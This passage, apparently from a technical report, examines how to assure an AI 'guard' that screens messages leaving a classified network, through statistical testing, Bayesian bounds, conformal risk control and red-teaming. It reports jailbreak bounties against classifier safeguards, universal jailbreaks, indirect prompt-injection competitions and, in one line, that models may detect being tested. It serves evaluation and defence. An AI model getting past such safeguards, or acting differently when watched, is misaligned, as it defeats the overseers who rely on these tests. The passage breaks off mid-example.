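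The modular protection profile comes from CLR Labs, a French testing laboratory. *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), the abstract for a talk listed under the laboratory's Ilyes Azouani in the 2026 ICCC programme, contrasts the proposal with evaluations that concentrate on attacking the model. The laboratory would instead use vulnerability analysis and conventional penetration tests to examine AI-specific assets, which for a guard might include the weights and the training data. This could produce good evidence that nobody can tamper with the model, but it would not show that a model that has not been tampered with makes the right decisions.

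The profile takes its definitions of those assets from draft EN 18282, CEN/CLC's *Artificial intelligence*. The draft covers five kinds of problem: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one. It also has sections on adversarial testing, red-teaming and acceptance criteria. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The planned publication date is January 2027.

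The draft supports the EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an agency with a guard on a classified network would probably be adopting the standard voluntarily. The agency would also need to consider more than the draft's stated aim of resilience against "unauthorized third parties", because a malicious insider may be authorized to submit messages to the guard.

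## How much can statistical testing establish?

Statistical testing can put an upper bound on how often a guard makes wrong releases in ordinary traffic. To show that the example guard meets its owner's limit, a tester would need about 547,000 non-releasable messages, and the guard would have to stop every one. A computer could process them in a few hours, but finding that many realistic messages and labelling them correctly would be hard. Published error rates on the nearest comparable tasks are also more than 10,000 times the owner's limit.

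### The bound when nothing fails

Suppose the guard has the same chance p of releasing each non-releasable message, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all n messages in a test is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the tester finds the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Biometric testers use the same result, which they call the 3/n rule.

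The owner tolerates a miss rate of 1 in 182,500, so n is 2.996 × 182,500, or about 547,000. If the guard misses one message, the tester has to include the probability of exactly one miss:

- (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is np ≈ 4.74, which requires about 866,000 messages.

| Misses in the test | Non-releasable messages needed | Equivalent traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 547,000 | 3.0 years |
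| 1 | 866,000 | 4.7 years |
| 2 | 1,149,000 | 6.3 years |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose he plans for no misses, sees one, and then carries on to 866,000 messages. A guard exactly at the owner's limit would then have a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent. If the developer retrains the model to fix the miss, the tester has to start the count again, because the earlier results apply to a different set of weights.

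A guard also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A guard that makes one wrong release every two years on average has only a 22 per cent chance of handling all 547,000 messages without a wrong release, and the chance rises to 74 per cent if it averages one every ten years.

Smaller tests support much weaker claims. After a test of 10,000 non-releasable messages with no misses, the tester can say only that the miss rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 55 wrong releases a year.

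At the speed of Thinking Machines Lab's deterministic test, one GPU could give 547,000 short answers in about six and a half hours. But only one in 20 of the guard's messages is non-releasable, so people would have to read about 10.9 million messages to find 547,000 non-releasable ones. One reviewer reading a message a minute, eight hours a day and 220 days a year, would need about 104 years.

### Ultra-reliability

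Aircraft control poses a more extreme version of this problem, because the required probability of failure can be one in a billion. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how much testing it would take to demonstrate this. If a system may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

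The two NASA researchers also considered ways to get the same result with less testing, and found that none of them worked.

One approach was to fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

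Another approach was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine the versions' outputs by vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two will almost never fail on the same input. But independence has to be shown, and shared failures can be too rare to appear in a test yet common enough to violate the reliability requirement. Butler and Finelli describe a case in which 100 years of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, yet the system would be hundreds of times less reliable than it would be if failures were independent. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if failures were independent.

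A tester needs about 1,500 non-releasable messages to show that one filter in a guard misses fewer than 1 in 500. Showing that two redundant filters together miss fewer than 1 in 182,500 takes 547,000 messages if the tester does not assume that the filters fail independently.

Butler and Finelli, however, use "ultra-reliable" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The example guard's limit of one wrong release a year is about 10⁻⁴ per hour, which they call moderate reliability. They also accept that testers could demonstrate very low failure rates for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can process test inputs much faster. A guard fits this description, but they warn that someone must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. With a stricter limit of one wrong release in 1,000 years, the test would need 547 million non-releasable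 messages, which would be impractical even for a guard.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after examining tests, reliability growth, redundancy and good engineering practice. Each supports a limited claim, and even a combination can fall several orders of magnitude short of what some systems need. Later writers often said the paper had set a fixed limit on what could be established, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect. They also thought that doubts about the *test oracle*, the procedure that decides whether an answer is right, had become more important because faster computers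 let testers simulate very long periods of operation.

*Does software have to be ultra reliable in safety critical systems?* (Bishop, 2013) questions whether the software itself must meet such extreme targets. It argues that engineers can claim higher levels of safety if they also count protection from outside the software. That helps when another system can prevent the accident. But once a guard wrongly releases information, it is already on the lower network, so any outside protection has to act before release.

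### Adding prior evidence

A Bayesian assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible miss rates, and updates it with the test results. The result depends heavily on the prior. A prior that treats every miss rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives about a 75 per cent chance of a year with no wrong releases after 547,000 messages without a miss. But there is no good reason to assume before testing that a miss rate of 90 per cent is as likely as one near zero.

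In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports. He might be 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is below some value but have no view about how the probability is spread on either side of it. Many priors fit these beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a general formula for that worst case, including when the tests produce no failures.

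The table below applies the zero-failure result to the example guard. Before testing, the assessor has some degree of confidence that the guard makes at most one wrong release in ten years.

| Confidence before testing | Worst-case chance of a year with no wrong release, before testing | The same, after 547,000 tests without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 45% | 84% |
| 90% | 81% | 89% |

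The first row shows that tests alone cannot satisfy an assessor this cautious. With no prior evidence, he can always suppose that a bad guard passed by luck. In the third row, the worst case after testing is a mediocre guard, since a terrible one would almost certainly have failed. This mediocre guard makes about 0.4 wrong releases a year, so it has a 30 per cent chance of passing the test and a 33 per cent chance of at least one wrong release in the following year.

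Even the 50 per cent is hard to justify for a neural model. Salako and Muhammad's examples of prior evidence include successful operation elsewhere, detailed code analysis and the quality of the development process. Nobody can analyse a model's weights in the way they can analyse code, and operation elsewhere counts only if the traffic was similar. Littlewood and Strigini point out that good practice and formal proof are evidence that software may be entirely free of faults. An assessor could reasonably believe this of a filter that checks fields against a list, but has no comparable reason to believe it of a model that judges prose.

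### What the calculation assumes

#### Tests that match real traffic

The bound applies to the kinds of message in the test, in the same proportions. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses the standard term *operational profile* for the distribution of demands a system meets in use. A model can be reliable for one user but not another because their profiles differ.

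For example, suppose a guard misses 1 in a million messages that state a secret openly and 1 in 1,000 that only let a reader infer one. If 1 per cent of an agency's non-releasable messages are of the second kind, the guard wrongly releases about two messages a year. At an agency where the figure is 10 per cent, the same guard wrongly releases about 18.

Testers can include more of the difficult messages and then reweight the results, provided they know how common such messages are in real traffic. This would make good use of a limited test budget. But if they just collect difficult cases and fix the failures, the number of fixes does not measure reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in some 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, whereas removing a single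 fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many failures.

The test also has to resemble real use closely enough that the model behaves the same way in both, and some language models may be able to detect when they are being tested.

#### Independent results

Test messages about the same operation, like biometric comparisons that share a face, are not fully independent. Survey statisticians allow for this with a rough formula. When messages come in groups of size g and results within a group have correlation r, the effective sample size is:

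- n / (1 + (g − 1)r)

If the messages come in groups of 100 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 547,000 messages provide only as much evidence as about 50,000 independent ones. That would support a limit of about 11 wrong releases a year rather than one.

Correlation between test results can weaken the conclusions more than this when there is little other evidence. Salako and Muhammad note that small departures from independence can significantly change the results of a conservative assessment. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, with weak prior evidence, a conservative assessor can become more doubtful about a system as it passes more tests. If results tend to repeat, even a mediocre system can produce a long run of successes, so the run is poor evidence of a low failure rate.

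#### Stable traffic and a stable model

If the agency collects three years of traffic from the live network, the model and its software will probably be out of date by the end. If it uses an archive, testing can finish quickly, but the messages will be about old operations, units and equipment. Zhao therefore treats a reliability claim as valid for one version under stated conditions, and asks assessors to specify in advance which changes would require a new assessment.

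#### Correct labels

Because labelling errors limit how low a miss rate a test can show, it matters how often reviewers disagree.

There seems to be no published rate at which trained release officers disagree about the same messages, but indirect evidence suggests that it is much higher than 1 in 182,500. In the historians' magazine Perspectives on History (2023), the head of the US State Department's declassification review describes ambiguous diplomatic cables on which experts "may reach conflicting results". *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) reports that earlier programs for finding exempt passages in government records performed differently when their training documents came from a different reviewer or a different official's files. Differences in the documents, as well as in judgement, could explain this, so it does not give a disagreement rate.

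An agency could directly measure how often officers disagree by giving two of them the same few thousand messages without telling either what the other decided. The experiment would be cheap and sensible to run before the large test, because if the officers disagreed on 1 message in 100, no number of test messages could show that a guard's true miss rate is 5.5 in a million.

#### No adversary

These limits do not apply when a sender deliberately words a message to get it past the guard. A guard could meet the 547,000-message standard and still release a particular disguised message every time.

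### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A conventional test records only whether the guard released or blocked each message. A test of a language model can record more, because the model assigns a probability to each answer. If the model blocks one message with a 0.001 per cent chance of releasing it and another with a 40 per cent chance, the second is a near miss. Near misses may indicate how often the model releases messages it should block.

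Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. They call the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to ln n, where a query with that score ranks in the top 1/n of the test.
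4. Extend the line to larger values of n.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the highest scores rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the sample size.

The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried to predict when versions of its Claude models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores rather than just the highest, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

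They also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. If a guard always gives the more probable answer, its miss rate is the share of queries above 50 per cent. These forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about six or seven. If the forecast for the example guard were one wrong release a year, the actual number could easily be six.

A calculation with invented figures shows why the forecasts are so uncertain. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 non-releasable messages, the top 1 in 100 have a release probability of at least 0.1 per cent. The forecast miss rate then depends heavily on the single highest probability:

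| Highest release probability among 1,000 messages | Forecast miss rate | Meets the owner's limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 47 million | Yes |
| 2% | 1 in 1.1 million | Yes |
| 5% | 1 in 56,000 | No |

The real method is steadier because it fits ten points instead of two, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it is sensitive to the particular queries in the test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more precise way to estimate individual elicitation probabilities, which could improve the inputs to such a forecast.

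Going from 1,000 messages to 182,500 is within the range of extrapolation that Jones and colleagues tested. However, they assumed that testing and later use involve the same kinds of query, and left changing traffic and adaptive attackers to later work. The method also needs the model's probabilities to indicate how close it is to failing. A model that blocks almost everything with near-certainty, but is confidently wrong about one rare kind of message, would show no near misses before it failed.

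A forecast could be a good early warning, but it is a poor substitute for the 547,000-message test. If a 1,000-message test produces no misses but the fitted line already crosses the owner's limit, the developer has a reason to stop before running the larger test.

### Referring doubtful messages to a person

A guard can release messages with a low risk score and send the rest to a reviewer. *Conformal risk control*, a statistical method from the early 2020s, sets the cut-off score so as to limit the expected error rate.

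The agency first runs the model on n non-releasable messages that it did not use in training. For any proposed cut-off, let k be the number that the guard would release automatically. To keep the miss rate at or below a target a, the agency chooses the highest cut-off for which:

- (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ a

The extra 1 allows for the next message, which might also be a miss. In the simplest case, k is 0 and the cut-off is just below the lowest score in the sample. If the next non-releasable message comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The chance that it has the lowest score, and so is released, is at most 1 in n + 1.

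The method makes no assumption about how the model works or how good it is. With a target of 1 in 10,000 and a sample of 20,000 non-releasable messages, the agency can use any cut-off that releases at most one of those messages. If the model is poor, the cut-off will be very low and nearly everything will go to the reviewer. The guarantee limits wrong releases but not the reviewer's workload, so a guard that referred every message would satisfy it.

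For the owner's limit of 1 in 182,500, the sample must contain at least 182,499 non-releasable messages, and the guard must refer every one of them. That sample size is a third of what the zero-failure test requires, because conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the average miss rate over all the samples that the agency might have collected. With the minimum sample, there is about a 37 per cent chance that the agency's cut-off will have a long-run miss rate above the limit.

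The guarantee also depends on most of the assumptions discussed above. The labels must be correct and future messages must resemble the sample, so the guarantee fails against a sender who learns which wordings get low scores.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. If nearly all the non-releasable messages go to an officer who wrongly approves 1 in 1,000, that officer will wrongly release about 180 messages a year. So the owner's limit may be too strict for people as well as models. The agency should measure how well its current reviewers perform before using the limit to reject a model.

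### Measured error rates on release tasks

#### The State Department's cables

The largest public example is the US State Department's review of old diplomatic cables. Classified records of historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years unless a reviewer exempts them. The Department reviews over 100,000 cables a year and expects the number to exceed 650,000 by 2030.

In October 2022, the US Department of State began a pilot with a model trained on its reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996. The model scores each cable between 0 and 1, with low scores favoring declassification and high scores favoring exemption (US Department of State, 2024). People review the cables with scores in between.

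Staff tested the model against human decisions about cables from 1997. Perspectives on History reports that 99.29 per cent of its decisions to declassify were correct, compared with 81.43 per cent of its decisions to keep a cable classified. The Department had deliberately made the model cautious, and reviewers check every decision to withhold. An official said at an event that the model was 97 per cent as accurate as people and that some of the remaining 3 per cent was due to problems with the data, according to Federal News Network.

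The 99.29 per cent figure means that about 7 in every 1,000 cables the model selected for declassification should have stayed classified. Subtracting it from 100 per cent does not give the miss rate, which is the number of these mistakes divided by the number of cables that needed protection.

For the 1998 cables, staff first reviewed a sample by hand and retrained the model on it, because both the topics and the current sensitivities had changed. The model then sorted the whole year's cables in 20 minutes:

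| Result | Cables | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 72,891 | 60% |
| Keep classified | 1,427 | 1% |
| No decision | 47,218 | 39% |

Reviewers then checked the results. By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the volume that people had to read by 80 per cent, according to the US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The Department had deliberately kept human review for quality checks, uncertain cables and changes in topic. It had also begun a pilot with another type of file.

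This is good evidence that a model can save a lot of work on a well-defined collection, but much weaker evidence for an unattended guard. The cables had a consistent format, and no sender was trying to get one past the model. They were also about 25 years old, so a mistake would usually do less harm than a leak about a current operation. The model also made its remaining errors after setting aside the cables that were difficult for it to classify. If the example guard set aside the same 39 per cent, people would have to review nearly 3,900 messages a day, which would take about 65 hours.

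#### Language models and exempt sentences

Larooij and Graus tested language models on a different release task. US law lets agencies withhold records of internal deliberation from the public so that officials can give frank advice. The researchers used 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents, 1,291 of which earlier annotators had marked as always deliberative. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, a low-cost commercial model, with Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on an agency's own hardware.

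They tried eight ways of prompting each model. Qwen found 46 per cent of the deliberative sentences when asked a simple question, and 80 per cent when the prompt asked it to reason in steps and included examples it had previously got wrong. Gemini found 81 per cent with the simple question. In each model's best run, about 45 per cent of the sentences it flagged were not deliberative, according to the annotators.

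Adding copies of a model did not help. When up to three copies of Qwen voted, with the second and third shown the earlier answers, they found only 40 per cent. A guard that blocked a message whenever any copy flagged it would do better than one that used a majority vote, but copies of one model are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

Deliberative advice differs from classified information, the models judged single sentences without the surrounding document, and larger models might do better. But the task has the same basic difficulty as the guard's, because no list of words can determine whether a sentence is exempt.

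#### Comparison with the required rate

The next table applies these error rates to the example guard's traffic. For the State Department model, it assumes that the guard automatically releases the same 60 per cent of messages and that the same share of those releases is wrong.

| Standard or system | Measured or required rate | Wrong releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's limit | 5.5 misses per million | 1 |
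| State Department model | 0.71% of releases wrong | About 15,500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, best prompt | 19% missed | About 35,000 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, best prompt | 20% missed | 36,500 |

The tasks differ too much for the figures to rank the systems, but the gap they show is so large that differences in the data are unlikely to explain all of it. A model trained specifically for one agency's messages might miss 100 times fewer than Qwen did, but it would still make about 365 wrong releases a year.

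A tester could discover this with far fewer than 547,000 messages. A guard that misses 20 per cent of non-releasable messages has a better than 95 per cent chance of missing at least one of the first 14, and a guard that misses 1 in 500 has the same chance of missing at least one of the first 1,500. An agency can therefore reject most unsuitable models with a few thousand well-labelled messages, and save the large test for a model that misses none of them.

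## How much can red-teaming establish?

Red-teaming can prove that someone can get a forbidden item past a safeguard and measure how much work that took, but it cannot show that a better attacker would need as much work. In the largest recent exercises on AI safeguards, testers always got something through, though on some systems this now takes them longer.

### Testing from a hypothesis

The criteria already demand hostile testing, but they expect testers to start from the design. A common way to do this is the *flaw hypothesis method*, which the System Development Corporation, later the developer of Blacker, worked out in the 1970s:

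1. The team studies the specifications and code and lists flaws that might exist.
2. It tests the likeliest and most serious of these, on paper or on the running system.
3. For each flaw it confirms, it asks what general mistake could have caused it, and looks for other results of the same mistake.
4. It proposes repairs.

The Common Criteria's handbook for evaluators, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), mentions this method as one that a national scheme might accept. Its own instructions for the top levels are similar. Evaluators must decide in advance which design evidence to examine, how to examine it and what kind of hypothesis to form. For example, they might check every interface specification for places where malformed input could do harm. They then test whether it does, and the results can suggest further hypotheses.

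A red team attacking a neural model has much less to work from. The testers know which attacks have worked on other models, and they may know which subjects release officers find hard to judge. But they have no description of how the model decides, so they cannot examine its decision process for a weak step. Anderson's objection to tiger teams, that their failure to break in shows very little, therefore applies in full.

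### Scoring an attack

Evaluators score the effort behind an attack by adding up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, then rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
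| Window of opportunity (access needed) | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 means the attack needs only basic attack potential. Totals of 10 to 13 are rated enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high, and 25 or more beyond high. A product that claims AVA_VAN.5, the vulnerability analysis in EAL6 and EAL7, fails if evaluators find any successful attack that scores below 25.

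Suppose a cleared analyst spends two weeks finding a wording that makes the example guard release a particular secret. He has some experience with language models, knows the agency's internal release rules and hides his attempts among his ordinary messages. The first column of scores below is for this attack. The other two are for an expert who spends a month preparing the message on a copy of the model and then needs only brief access to the guard. In one case he has to obtain closely held weights, and in the other the developer built the guard on a model that anyone can download.

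| Factor | Analyst | Expert, secret weights | Expert, public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **12** | **26** | **15** |
| **Rating** | Enhanced-basic | Beyond high | Moderate |

The analyst's attack would cause the guard to fail AVA_VAN.3, two levels below the one EAL6 requires. The expert's attack would count against the guard at AVA_VAN.5 if the weights were public, but not if they were secret. A developer who starts from a public model therefore loses up to 11 points.

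The scores are rough. The Common Criteria describe the point values as "not mathematically proven" and allow adjustments for different technologies. They also warn that several vulnerabilities combined may make a product weaker than their individual scores indicate.

For a conventional mechanism, evaluators can sometimes calculate the elapsed time. In the handbook's example, a login asks each user for a numerical code, and the shortest codes allow 5,026 possibilities. An attacker making 60 guesses an hour needs about 42 hours on average, and the attack scores only 1 point. Nobody can count the wordings that would get a secret past a neural model, so evaluators have to use the time their testers took, which depends partly on luck.

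A single total for an attacker's effort may also hide too much. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring risks to machine-learning models, could not reduce that effort to one value. It gives four values, which evaluators have to interpret separately, and includes a case study on autonomous vehicles.

### ISO/IEC 25959

ISO/IEC 25959 is a proposed standard for adapting these scores to deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind modern neural models. The British Standards Institution (not the German BSI) put the proposal out for comment as *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*. According to the proposal, the general table contains nothing specific to attacks on deep learning. Its four levels also do not match the three in EU cybersecurity rules.

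Evaluators must search published research for attacks that might work on a product. Between 2022 and 2024, about 2,750 papers had "adversarial attacks" in their titles, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. If attacks were suitably scored for the effort they need, a laboratory could set aside those that need more than the product claims to resist.

The new table would express the five factors in terms researchers already use, such as whether the attacker can see inside the model, how much GPU time he needs and how many queries he must send. For the riskiest uses, evaluators would assume that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and defences, which would be sensible for a guard on a classified network.

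The planned standard is for image recognition, though others may use it. Some of it would not apply to text. An altered image is a better attack if people cannot see the alteration, whereas a reworded message must keep enough of its meaning for the recipient to use it.

ISO/IEC began the project on 18 September 2025, and in June 2026 ISO still listed it at the preparatory stage. According to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the abstract of a talk scheduled for 1 October, the editors were still developing attack scenarios. The talk would also cover threats to language models and AI agents. A later project might try out the scores on a sample product. For now, evaluators who score an attack on a guard have to adapt the general table themselves.

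### The largest exercises

The best-documented exercises tested Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers*, neural models that monitor a chatbot and stop it from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their function is similar to a guard's, although the information is dangerous rather than classified. Testers looked for a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that gets detailed answers to all or nearly all of a set of forbidden questions.

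*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first exercise. Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours and submitting 113 reports. No report described a method that got the chatbot to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, this prototype refused about 44 per cent of the chatbot's ordinary traffic. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the chatbot's refusal rate, but the researchers tested it with automated attacks instead of people. It blocked over 95 per cent of the attacks, compared with 14 per cent for the same chatbot without classifiers.

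In February 2025, Anthropic opened a protected chatbot to the public for a week. Its announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak it, in more than 300,000 chats. For five days, nobody got it to answer all eight test questions. Four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four later systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They count a flaw as high-risk if exploiting it yields answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions.

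| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Redesigned classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version. The person who found its one high-risk flaw needed 30.

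The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, has sponsored public competitions with a different aim, in which competitors try to make an AI agent do something harmful by planting instructions in material it will read. This matters for a guard because its model also reads text that an attacker may have written. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on one competition with 13 models from nine developers. Its 464 participants held 271,588 chats and submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 (about 13 per cent) succeeded. The competition now recurs, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026 and a three-week public bounty.

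AISI's testers have found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But finding jailbreaks for biological misuse took them 40 times as long with one model as with another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

### Why a repair proves less

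Some flaws red teams find are ordinary defects. One report in Anthropic's first exercise looked like a universal jailbreak, but it resulted from an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Engineers can fix such an error in one place and check that the output now stops when it should.

A flaw in the model's judgement is harder to repair. The developer can retrain the model on the successful attack and many variations of it, then try them all again. If the model now blocks them, the developer knows only that it blocks those messages. In ordinary software, an analyst who finds a missing check can search the code for other places where it is missing. Nobody can search a model's weights for other results of the same mistake, so the third step of the flaw hypothesis method fails. Retraining may also create new flaws, because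 it changes weights that affect other decisions.

The A1 pass rule allows a few correctable implementation flaws but no design flaws. It is hard to apply to a neural guard because the model has no separate design to check it against. If the guard releases a reworded secret, nobody can tell which kind of flaw caused the release.

Developers can sometimes do better than retraining on examples. When further tests revealed two types of attack on the previous generation of classifiers, Anthropic redesigned the classifier to assess each answer together with the question. After the redesign, testers found high-risk flaws about half as often, but they still found some in the redesigned classifier and in both versions that followed it. This pattern is usual, since attackers have defeated many published defences by adapting to them.

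Old attacks are still worth keeping. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier public challenge whose organisers add competitors' attacks to benchmarks for testing other models. An agency could build a similar collection and run it against the guard after every retraining. This would be an easy way to catch an old flaw that had come back, though the guard could pass and still release the next variation of an old attack.

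### A stricter standard for a guard

Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because someone trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions. But a guard can do serious damage by releasing one fact, and by that standard the prototype did badly. For each of the ten questions, at least four reports got an answer with half the detail of an unprotected model's, and for the easiest question, more than 30 did. Sharma and colleagues think these figures overstate the leaks, because many of the answers exploited the grading and were less useful than they appeared. In the public demonstration, all 339 participants got past the first question.

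The refusal rates probably also understate how often a guard would block releasable messages. If the example guard blocked 0.05 per cent of its 9,500 releasable messages, about five a day would need a reviewer. At the prototype's rate of 44 per cent, it would be 4,180. But most chatbot users never mention chemical weapons, and Sharma and colleagues saw refusals increase more on harmless chemistry questions than on general traffic. A guard is likely to have the same difficulty with most of its messages, because releasable and non-releasable messages from a Secret network often concern the same units and operations.

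### What failure and delay are worth

The first exercise shows that failed attacks establish little. None of the 183 active testers found a universal jailbreak, but by the 3/n rule this is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.6 per cent among similar people. In the later public demonstration, 4 of 339 people (1.2 per cent) got through all the questions. That rate is within the bound, so the break should not have been a surprise. The bound also assumes that attackers are a random sample of such people, whereas an intelligence service would choose its best people.

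A different group of testers can also overturn a good result. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Time-to-break is more informative because developers can measure it and compare systems, but the comparisons need care. The rate of high-risk flaws in Anthropic's production version was 3.7 times lower than in the previous generation. At the earlier rate, testers would have found between three and four flaws in 198,000 attempts, and would have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding no more than one, so the improvement could be partly luck. Anthropic had also changed the questions and payments between rounds. AISI's 40-fold increase is harder to attribute to luck.

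These gains barely raise the attack-potential score. An attack that takes minutes and one that takes several hours both score 0 for elapsed time. Thirty hours is about four working days, which scores 1. The one universal jailbreak of the redesigned classifier took 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, which scores 4. Most of the 25 points that AVA_VAN.5 requires would have to come from other factors or from slowing the attacker down.

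A guard can greatly slow an attacker down. Testers of the production version made about 114 attempts an hour, so the person who succeeded in 30 hours may have made around 3,400. If a guard allowed each sender three blocked messages a day, that many attempts would take about three years. This would score 19 points for time and 10 for difficult access, enough to pass without counting expertise. The limit would not help if the attacker could practise on a copy of the model, or on one similar enough for the results to carry over.

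A successful attack sets an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs, but an accrediting official needs a lower limit, which no number of failed attacks can provide. Red-teaming is therefore better suited to rejecting a guard, or to choosing between two guards, than to approving one. For a fair comparison, the agency should give every team the same secrets to extract, the same access and the same pay. It should record the hours spent by testers who gave up as well as by those who succeeded, since averaging only the successes makes the guard look easier to break than it is. Some testers of each new version should be new to the guard, because the old team will tend to repeat the attacks that the developer has just trained the model to block.

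## Can a neural model be formally verified?

People can formally verify small neural models, and a proof covers every input in a defined region, which no number of failed attacks can do. But the largest network in the latest public competition has only 138 million parameters, and the proofs about it cover only changes to particular images. For a guard, the main obstacle, more than size, is that a proof needs a mathematical statement to prove, and nobody has one for "this text reveals nothing classified".

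### What a verifier proves

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of possible inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. It tries to prove that every input in the region gives an output in the set. It may instead find a counterexample, an input in the region with an unacceptable output, or reach its time limit without an answer.

The simplest method uses *interval bounds*. The verifier works through the network and calculates the lowest and highest value that each part could have. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and blocks an item if its output y is positive:

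- h = max(0, x1 − x2)
- y = h − 0.1

Let the region contain every input with x1 between 0.5 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. The proof has three steps:

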